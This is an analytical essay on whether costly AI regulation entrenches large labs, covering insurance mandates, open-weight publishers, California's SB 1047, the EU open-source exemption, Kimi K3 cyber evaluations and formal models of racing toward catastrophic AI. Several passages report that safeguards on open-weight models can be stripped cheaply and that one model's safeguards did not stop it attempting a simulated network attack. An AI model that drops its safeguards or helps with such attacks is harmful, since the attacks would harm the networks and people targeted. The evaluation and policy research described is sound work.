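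In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to work out when each side is right. Insurance creates moral hazard: people take less care once somebody else will pay. Insurance therefore reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts, such as inspections, safety conditions, deductibles and research, outweigh this effect. Critics Trout cites have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and encouraging customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

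Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers could help most with catastrophic risks to people other than the product's users. Developers already have a reason to prevent ordinary product failures, because they would lose customers. The article therefore recommends a narrow mandate, under which a single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders.

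Whether this mandate entrenches large labs depends more on how narrow it is than on who the insurer is. A broad mandate would make every startup buy a policy, including those whose products could never cause a catastrophe. Trout's version would exempt those startups and place the premiums on companies that can afford them. But a small company with a dangerous model might fall outside the mandate, just as it might fall below a revenue threshold.

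Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. If the law accepted captives, a large lab could meet its duty by paying premiums to an insurer it owns, avoiding an outside insurer's charges and inspections, while a startup would still have to buy a policy from an outside insurer. The bar would therefore remove one of the incumbents' cost advantages and make inspections more independent.

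If insurers cannot judge safety directly, they may base prices on things they can see, such as a company's age, reputation and past claims. A careful new company might then pay more than a careless old one to insure against the same risk. CSIS would address this by having licensed independent organisations check AI systems against common standards. A startup would still have to pay for the check, but a good result could lower its premium.

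### Mutual pools, scaled cover and exemptions

A mutual pool could help small developers, depending on how it sets its fees. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and a startup with $10 million in revenue form a pool, and each has expected losses of $100 million a year. If fees are proportional to risk, the startup owes $100 million and cannot afford to join. If fees are proportional to revenue, it owes about $20,000 and its two competitors cover nearly all of its expected losses, so they would have good reason to demand control over what it releases.

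That control would be a problem even for a startup that could afford the fees. In a mutual for frontier developers, the incumbents would join first and could set the terms for later members. They might ask a new competitor for details of an unreleased model or overstate the model's risk. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring the mutual to admit every qualified developer on the same terms and to have independent staff, rather than members, set premiums and review confidential information. But members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have more reason than an ordinary insurer to find out what causes them.

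The required cover could also vary with the worst harm a model could plausibly do. If a scheduling assistant could cause at most $20 million in damage, with a 1 percent chance of doing so, its maker would need $20 million of cover at a fair premium of $200,000. Specialist insurers already sell policies of that size. Matching cover to risk would free most startups from the burden in the example, but somebody would have to assess each model. The illustrative $580,000 audit would cost nearly three times the premium, so low-risk products would need a much cheaper assessment.

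Scaling cover to potential harm does not help a small company whose model could cause $10 billion in damage. It would still owe a premium of $100 million, however low its revenue. Publishers of open-weight models may have particular trouble, because an insurer would have to price the risk of what strangers might do with modified copies.

Legislators could exempt small firms. In the example, an exemption would cut the startup's expected cost from $100 million to $0.5 million and keep it in business, but would leave its victims with almost no compensation. As a compromise, legislators could require only as much cover as insurers sell. A $50 million policy would have a fair premium of $0.5 million, which the startup could afford. Together with the startup's own assets, the policy would give victims up to $100 million, which is twice what they could recover without it but only 1 percent of the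 harm.

A public fund could pay the rest. Shavell mentions such funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. New Jersey's was financed partly by motor insurers. If a levy on revenue financed an AI fund, the levy would fall mainly on the largest labs and so would not entrench them. CSIS suggests a federal backstop for the most extreme losses, modelled on US law for nuclear accidents. A fund or a backstop would compensate victims without closing small companies, but would not give the startup a reason to run its $0.4 million safety test.

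Direct safety rules can supply that reason. Shavell notes that they work even on a firm with no assets, provided the firm must comply before it begins the risky activity. They do not make the firm pay for the risk that remains after it complies, so it may still take on too many risky projects. Exempting small developers from insurance would be easier to defend if they still had to test for the most dangerous capabilities, much as small toy makers still had to have their paint tested for lead.

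## Open-weight developers and academic researchers

Insurers would find it hard to price the risk of what strangers might do with copies of an open-weight model. The same difficulty makes many other cost-raising rules more burdensome for open-weight publishers than for closed labs, and some impossible to follow once a model is public.

### Why the same duty costs more

Suppose a closed lab and an open-weight publisher each have a model with a million users, and each pay $580,000 for an audit. If all the closed lab's users pay for its model, the audit costs 58 cents per customer. Most users of the open model run it themselves or pay another company to host it. If only 2 percent of its million users pay the publisher, the audit costs $29 per customer.

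The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. This gave it a practical reason to let other providers sell access.

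Publishers can still earn money from open-weight models. Moonshot's licence requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, which may let Moonshot charge the largest hosts. Alibaba charges companies to run its open Qwen models on its cloud. But a publisher that competes with other sellers of its own model will usually earn less per user than a closed lab.

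An open-weight developer also can't keep track of every modified copy of its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Alibaba could not realistically inspect them all, and people may have made others without publishing them.

### What a publisher can do after release

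An open-weight publisher can test a model before release as well as any lab can, but it has more to test because it has to consider what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards. A closed lab can rely partly on filters and on monitoring its customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If an open-weight publisher discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can warn people and fix its own copy, but it can't change the copies others have already downloaded.

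Open-weight developers can report only some incidents. A closed lab can search its logs for misuse, while an open-weight developer learns from victims, researchers or the news that someone has misused a copy of its model. It can comply with a rule to report the incidents it hears about, perhaps at lower cost than a closed lab, but the regulator will learn less.

The publisher of an open-weight model can shut it down on its own servers but not on anyone else's. A law that required publishers to be able to shut down every copy would therefore ban open release.

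A developer that publishes a model's weights can face liability for as long as copies circulate. A closed lab can limit its exposure by blocking a suspicious customer or retiring an old model. An open-weight developer has to take all its precautions before release, and under strict liability it could still owe damages years later for what a stranger did with a modified copy. A negligence standard is easier on open-weight developers, but a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a product that nobody can recall.

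### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

The bill also covered derivatives, including unmodified copies, many modified copies and copies combined with other software. An early draft from the California Legislature lightened the duties of developers who could give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, even if it was later modified. By July 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill required developers to give reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk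 of critical harm.

Open-weight developers objected that they could not give assurances about changes strangers made to their models. They also feared that the shutdown duty would force them to build in a "kill switch", and that people who adapted their models would become regulated developers. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. Meta had the most direct interest because it was then the leading American publisher of large open-weight models.

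A California Assembly committee rejected the kill-switch objection because the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers controlled. The legislature amended the bill in August to address the other two objections. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of an advocacy group that supported the bill. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties. A developer would be responsible for a critical harm only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" it. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help, the developer would not be liable.

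| Duty | Requirement in the final bill | Copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess the risks of the model and its derivatives | Included in the tests before release |
| Incident reports | Report within 72 hours | Excluded |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and operation | Excluded |
| Liability | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Included if the model materially enabled the harm |

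The amendments removed the duties that nobody could meet after release, but open-weight publishers would still have been worse off than closed labs. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's precautions with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". Closed labs could cite their monitoring of customers, but open-weight publishers cannot monitor their users. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so a licence that made users responsible for all harm might not have protected the publisher.

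Developers also had to file a compliance statement every year while a model remained in use. A closed lab could stop filing by retiring the model, but an open-weight publisher might have had to keep filing for as long as anyone used its model, depending on how courts read the clause.

Little of this would have directly affected small open-weight developers. Arcee's $20 million training run was far below the $100 million threshold. The larger danger for startups was that a company like Meta would stop releasing the models that startups built on. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no comparable duty to test for other people's modifications.

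### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts certain open-source developers from some paperwork. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an eligible developer does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model. An eligible developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either.

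To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms, but almost any other restriction on use disqualifies the model. The developer also must not make money from the model, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

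Kimi K3's licence would fail this test because it requires large hosting businesses to get a separate agreement. A publisher must choose between the exemption and one of the few ways to earn money from its model. If the documentation costs $40,000, as in the earlier illustration, any publisher that can charge large hosts more than that would be better off giving up the exemption. The exemption mainly helps publishers that planned to earn nothing from their models, and even they lose it if their model poses systemic risk.

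The EU is clearer than SB 1047 about large modifications. Anyone whose modification passes the one-third compute threshold becomes responsible for the modified version. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a change would affect systemic risk. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the threshold, so the rule does not shift responsibility for the modification that worries critics most.

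A publisher can avoid the EU duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The exclusion saves the publisher money, but a startup could have to document a model it did not train.

### When an exemption changes what developers publish

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) worked out when an exemption would persuade a developer to open its model. In their formal model, a developer chooses a level of openness from 0 (no release) to 1 (fully open). A specialist company then adapts the AI model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets the openness level θ that earns an exemption and the cost p that the developer must pay if its model falls short.

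Opening the model makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve and saves the developer some of the cost of running it. In return, the developer gives up sales revenue for a gain in reputation, and has to document and release the model. It keeps the model closed if

p < θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's original performance, which also determines the cost of opening it, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. The developer's share of revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is ε and its cost of running the model is c, each per unit of performance. The expression in square brackets is roughly what the developer would lose by opening the model fully. Better models and stricter definitions of openness therefore require a higher p to change the developer's decision.

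If the penalty p is too low, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If p and θ are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how good the model is. In one example, the model's original performance is 0.1. Without a rule, the developer keeps it almost closed, and the specialist improves it only to 0.102. Some combinations of p and θ lead the developer to open it further, and both companies end up better off. When the original performance is 1, a rule that makes the developer open its model makes the specialist better off and the developer worse off.

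In the EU, p corresponds to the cost of the duties that an open-source developer avoids. If that is about $40,000, a company is very unlikely to give away a model worth millions in sales to save it. A much more expensive duty could encourage open release if open-source developers were exempt, but would discourage it if they were not.

Qiu and colleagues' model leaves out safety risks, and because it has only one developer and one specialist, it cannot show whether openness helps entrants challenge incumbents. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* adds a competing developer and examines a law that requires full openness. An incumbent may charge a low fee at first because it expects customers to stay. Once full openness makes it easy for them to leave, the incumbent may raise the fee, and customers can end up worse off.

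### Kimi K3 and the dispute over bans

Kimi K3 scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower price, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Its success shifted the American debate from costs to bans. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

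*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter that technology companies published on July 24, argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It asks for computing for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, rather than restrictions on open weights. By early August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories included Google and OpenAI, although both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

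Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American labs from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

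In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses choose them for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at a similar price. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) lists several of the chairmen's recommendations, which range from a ban on certain uses to support for American publishers.

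| Proposal | Kind of measure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models (reportedly under discussion in July) | Ban | Companies that rely on them, including startups |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (House chairmen) | Ban on certain uses | Contractors and infrastructure operators |
| Require an "AI bill of materials" (House chairmen) | Added cost | Companies that build products with AI |
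| Test all sufficiently capable models (Amodei) | Added cost, but possibly a ban for models that fail | Developers of those models |
| Build an American open-weight initiative (House chairmen) | Public support | Probably taxpayers |

A general ban would probably entrench the large American labs more than any audit, because it would remove the cheap Chinese models that now limit how much those labs can charge. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash could afford to replace these models, but a startup whose product depends on low prices might not survive.

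An American bill could offer a substitute. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the September bill, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones without banning or taxing either kind.

Amodei's proposal would apply the same rules to open and closed models, but open-weight publishers would have fewer ways to respond to a failed test. A closed lab could add filters, monitor customers or sell only to approved users, and then try again. Safeguards are less useful to an open-weight publisher because users can remove them from their own copies. Amodei pointed to research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, and argued that tests should decide whether such methods work. Until tests show that they do, an open-weight publisher might be unable to release a model with a dangerous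 capability that a closed lab could sell under supervision.

The exemption would help most startups. But, as with compulsory insurance, the burden would remain on small companies that cheaply matched the frontier.

### When a higher cost is a fair price

Open-weight publishers' higher costs may be justified if their models do more harm to other people. Suppose a release adds a 0.1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, and a publisher that pays none of it shifts that cost to potential victims. Charging the publisher $10 million might drive it out of business, but on this argument the release wasn't worth its full cost, which includes the expected harm.

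Open release can also benefit people who never pay the publisher. If a model saves its users $30 million and causes $10 million in expected harm, its release is worth $20 million to society. But a publisher with no revenue would abandon the release rather than pay $10 million. A law that charges publishers for the harm they cause therefore also needs some way to pay them for the benefits, perhaps through public funding, or it will stop some releases that are worth making.

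The argument also supports only charges that vary with risk. A $580,000 audit costs the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so it is a poor way to charge for risk.

The risk that matters is the harm that attackers do with an open-weight model beyond what they could have done anyway with closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools. The best public test of Kimi K3 is in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The model attempted a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

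In another test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks as of June.

These results show that K3 could help attack small, weakly defended networks, but not how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refused. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a real network.

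Later models may pose a greater risk. The House Homeland Security Committee cited a September report by an American AI developer on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its assessment deserves some caution, but the committee noted that the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

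The committee also pointed to breaches in the autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence of actual harm, but it doesn't establish whether the attacker needed an open-weight model.

Controlled trials would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask similar groups of testers to attempt the same simulated attack, one group with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, one with a closed model as sold to the public and one with ordinary tools. If the first group did much better, that would support a higher charge on open release. Investigators of real attacks could also record which model the attacker used and which alternatives were available.

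The benefits to defenders need measuring too. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers can find and fix more flaws. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. The evidence could therefore justify a high charge for biological capabilities and a much lower one for coding or cyber capabilities.

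### Academic researchers

The American state laws barely affect academic research, because universities do not train models with enough computation to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rental price used earlier, a $1 million grant buys about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of that threshold. New York exempts academic research, but its universities were unlikely to face the burden anyway.

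A well-funded group could afford to train a model that reaches the EU's basic threshold of 10²³ operations, which takes about $140,000 of computing. But *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, describes full or partial exemptions for models built for research.

The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A university group that publishes a model purely for research may therefore have no obligations under the Act, but it could have to provide documentation if it released the model with a company or through a spin-off.

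Computing costs exclude academics far more than these laws do. Even free weights can be expensive to use. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $29,000 a month before any training.

Cost-raising rules affect academics mainly by changing which models other people publish. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, and closed labs generally sell access only to their models' answers. If a testing or liability rule led Moonshot or Alibaba to stop publishing weights, these researchers would lose the most capable models they can study, even if the law exempted universities.

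A research exemption is still easy to provide, and it saves small groups the cost of legal advice. Legislators would need to limit it to non-commercial work, because a company could otherwise sell a model that a university had trained for it.

Public computing would help more. SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but it would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it. Calvin says the August amendments moved CalCompute to the University of California to support academic and open-source research. At the prices above, $10 million would let 28 research groups run Kimi K3 for a year, but it would pay for only about 7 percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Public computing on this scale could help academics study frontier models, but not build competing ones.

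The form of the support also matters. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* finds that subsidizing the use of a commercial model can lead its developer to raise the usage fee by more than the subsidy. The result concerns companies that build applications, but credits for academics to use closed models might have a similar effect. Giving researchers computing to run open-weight models avoids this problem because the weights are free.

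Shared testing could help both academics and small publishers. The British and American institutes already run the same cyber tests on models from different developers. If governments let developers use such results to meet testing requirements, small publishers would not have to design their own tests or hire specialists. They would still face liability after release, and the institutes might not keep up with demand.

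## Whether fewer labs race more slowly

If a cost-raising rule drives out small developers, the remaining labs might race less because they have fewer rivals. Nobody has tested this idea on real labs, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models, plus one experiment with volunteers. In most of the models, equally strong rivals race more slowly or more safely when there are fewer of them, but in one model they race most recklessly when there are exactly two. Cost-raising rules also tend to remove developers who are far behind, and the leaders have little reason to slow down when a distant follower drops out.

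### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70 percent probability and otherwise causes a disaster.

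A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if the team wins, and each team wins less often when there are more teams, so it has less reason to be careful. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, each of the n teams sets its safety at µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If µ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the probability to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

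Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but they rarely win a crowded race. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a µ of 6 makes capability far more important than risk-taking. With that µ and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. If µ is only 1, the chance rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

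When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. The runner-up could overtake it only by making its AI less safe than the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. The leader therefore sets its safety level at the gap divided by e, the highest level at which the runner-up would not want to do this.

For example, let the enmity be 1 and the three teams' capabilities be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster with 90 percent probability. If the weakest team drops out, nothing changes. If the runner-up drops out instead, the lead grows to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40 percent.

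Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes this version of the race more dangerous. But the teams they add have random capabilities, which on average brings the top two closer together, whereas a cost-raising rule mostly removes the weakest teams. Real labs know roughly how their capabilities compare because they can test each other's released models, though not unreleased ones. The version with known capabilities is therefore probably the best guide to late 2026, and in that version removing the weakest teams does not make the race safer.

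### Effort and the date of discovery

Economists had modelled similar races decades earlier, but without the risk of disaster. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), firms compete to make a discovery, and each pays a lump sum at the start for a constant chance of success per year. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption, so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds.

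That change reverses the result. *Innovation and product market concentration* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2017) explains that adding rivals leads each firm to do less research in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. In both, an extra rival makes each firm less likely to win. In Loury's model, the firm's research costs the same as before, so it does less. In Lee and Wilde's, the race also ends sooner, so the firm expects to pay for fewer years of research, and this saving is large enough that it does more research each year.

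AI labs have both kinds of cost. Anthropic's long-term commitments to buy and lease computing capacity resemble Loury's lump sum, while salaries and short-term chip rentals resemble running costs. So it is unclear whether a lab would do more or less research after a rival left.

Even if each remaining lab works harder, the discovery may come later, because its expected date depends on the labs' combined rate. Suppose three labs each make a breakthrough at a rate of 10 percent a year, so the expected wait is 3.3 years. If one leaves and the other two raise their rates to 12 percent, the wait grows to 4.2 years. Each would have to reach 15 percent to keep the wait at 3.3 years.

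Delbono and Lambertini simulated total research spending by firms that also compete to sell their products. If research is unproductive or firms are impatient, total spending is highest with a single firm. If research is productive and the breakthrough is large, spending rises with every extra firm. If research is productive but the breakthrough is small, spending peaks at three firms, so a fall from five firms to three would increase it. But each firm's research has diminishing returns, so the same total spending brings the discovery sooner when it is split among more firms.

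A routine new model is a small improvement, while AI that could take over most research would be a very large one. Based on these simulations, removing a strong competitor would be more likely to reduce research in the race for that kind of AI than in the race for the next routine model.

### How much danger a month of delay must remove

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership and share a risk of catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

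Going slower gives safety research more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also delays profits and gives rivals a better chance of winning. Each lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction the hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers earlier profits. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's total value. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

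The first term contains N because each lab in Gan's main version causes only 1/N of the danger. A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own share, so delay must be N times as effective to be worth the wait. The second term grows with the number of rivals a lab can beat to the prize.

For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. These are percentages of cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be just r, because all the labs would arrive together and none would lose its place.

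| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 10.6 or 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real labs or risks. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs spend half their computing on research, and set κ to produce that share. Because the three-lab row is an input, only the other rows are results. Four and five labs have the same outcome because both groups reach the 95 percent maximum that the safety share leaves available.

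The contest matters less when the starting risk is lower. If three racing labs start with a 25 percent risk, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points if they start at 75 percent. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed research share.

The size of the prize matters as much as the number of labs. If a head start counted for half as much, three labs would take 29.4 months with a 49 percent risk, slightly slower and safer than two labs racing at the original κ. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model might reduce the value of a head start without removing any labs.

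### When every lab brings its own danger

In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given research share is the same for two labs as for five. This isolates the effect of incentives, but it also makes each remaining lab responsible for a larger part of the danger when another lab leaves. In reality, a competitor's closure probably does not make a lab's models more dangerous.

Gan therefore also considers labs that each carry a fixed amount of danger. By the paper's formula, going from three labs to two then lowers the hurdle from 8.3 percent to only 7.5 percent, rather than to 5.0 percent. A calculation Gan made for another purpose shows roughly what would follow. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. By the paper's timing formula, the two active labs finish in about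 20 months, only two months later than they would with a third lab of equal strength in the race.

Most of that reduction in risk comes from having one fewer dangerous lab. If the other two had not slowed down at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 60 percent.

The two-month delay also depends on what happens to the third lab's chips. Gan gives each lab its own computing power, which disappears when the lab closes. If the two remaining labs bought the chips and kept their research share at 35 percent, the timing formula would give a takeoff period of just under 18 months, eliminating the delay. A bankrupt startup would have few chips to sell, but the closure of a large lab might barely slow the frontier if other labs bought its chips.

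### Why publishing everything ends the race

In Gan's model, labs stop racing if they all publish their capability findings fully and immediately, because they then share one frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also adds to the whole industry's progress and danger. Since a lab contributes the same fraction to both, it weighs progress against danger as the industry would under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent and the takeoff period lasts 69 months. Removing only the prize for speed, with findings still private, would leave the share at 0.33 percent.

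Real releases are much less complete. Rivals who have Kimi K3's weights still do not know everything Moonshot learned while training the model. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can use it to get ahead. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

A cost-raising rule that made developers stop publishing would move the industry further from Gan's ideal. But today's partial openness may increase the pressure to race, because followers can catch up using published work while leaders keep their newest findings private. Gan also interprets catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the result does not cover the misuse that critics of open-weight models fear.

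### When two rivals are the most reckless number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the paper's model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning a prize. But if any player loosens restrictions past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

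The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A player with tighter restrictions can loosen them to match without adding risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player who values winning most determines how safe that level can be, since that player has the strongest reason to loosen restrictions further.

A single developer would take less risk because it has nobody to beat. Two rivals take the most risk if no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. As more players join, slightly loosening safety becomes less likely to decide who wins, but each would still bear the full loss from a catastrophe. In one case where the prize is worth a tenth of that loss and the contest strongly favours the most powerful technology, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players, 39 percent with three and 32 percent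 with five.

Polborn's result looks like the opposite of Gan's, but some algebra on the two papers' formulas shows that they have a common core. This comparison is a derivation from the papers, and neither contains it. Let v be the value of the prize divided by what a lab would lose in a catastrophe even if it did not win the prize. Polborn's pressure to be reckless, and the contest part of Gan's hurdle when each lab carries a fixed amount of danger, are both proportional to

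(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

The expression is zero for a single lab and peaks at N = 1 + √(1 + v). If v is 3, as in Gan's scenario, the peak is at three labs.

| Value of v | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.100** | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.300 | **0.333** | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.485 | **0.500** | 0.492 |

Going from three labs to two therefore raises the pressure by 5 percent when v is 0.5 and lowers it by 10 percent when v is 3. Both changes are small compared with the effect of removing the last rival, which eliminates the pressure.

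The value of v probably differs between companies. Google has a large business apart from frontier AI, so it has a lot to lose even if another lab wins. A lab whose investors expect it to lead may be worth little in second place, which makes its v higher. Nobody has measured v for real labs, so these models cannot settle whether three labs would race harder than two.

The models also differ in how extra labs affect the danger. In Polborn's model, ten equally reckless labs are no more dangerous than one, because only the loosest restrictions count. In Gan's version with fixed danger per lab, every lab could cause the catastrophe, so total risk rises as the number of labs grows from one to five, even where the pressure on each lab falls. Polborn's assumption fits a danger that any sufficiently advanced model would pose, while Gan's fits accidents that depend on how each lab trains and controls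 its own models.

### Dividing the same resources among more labs

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler race in which teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others. Unsafe teams move faster but may suffer a setback. If two teams race for a prize that is close, and being unsafe makes a team 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below 78 percent. When that chance is between 33 and 78 percent, the teams would do better if they all stayed safe.

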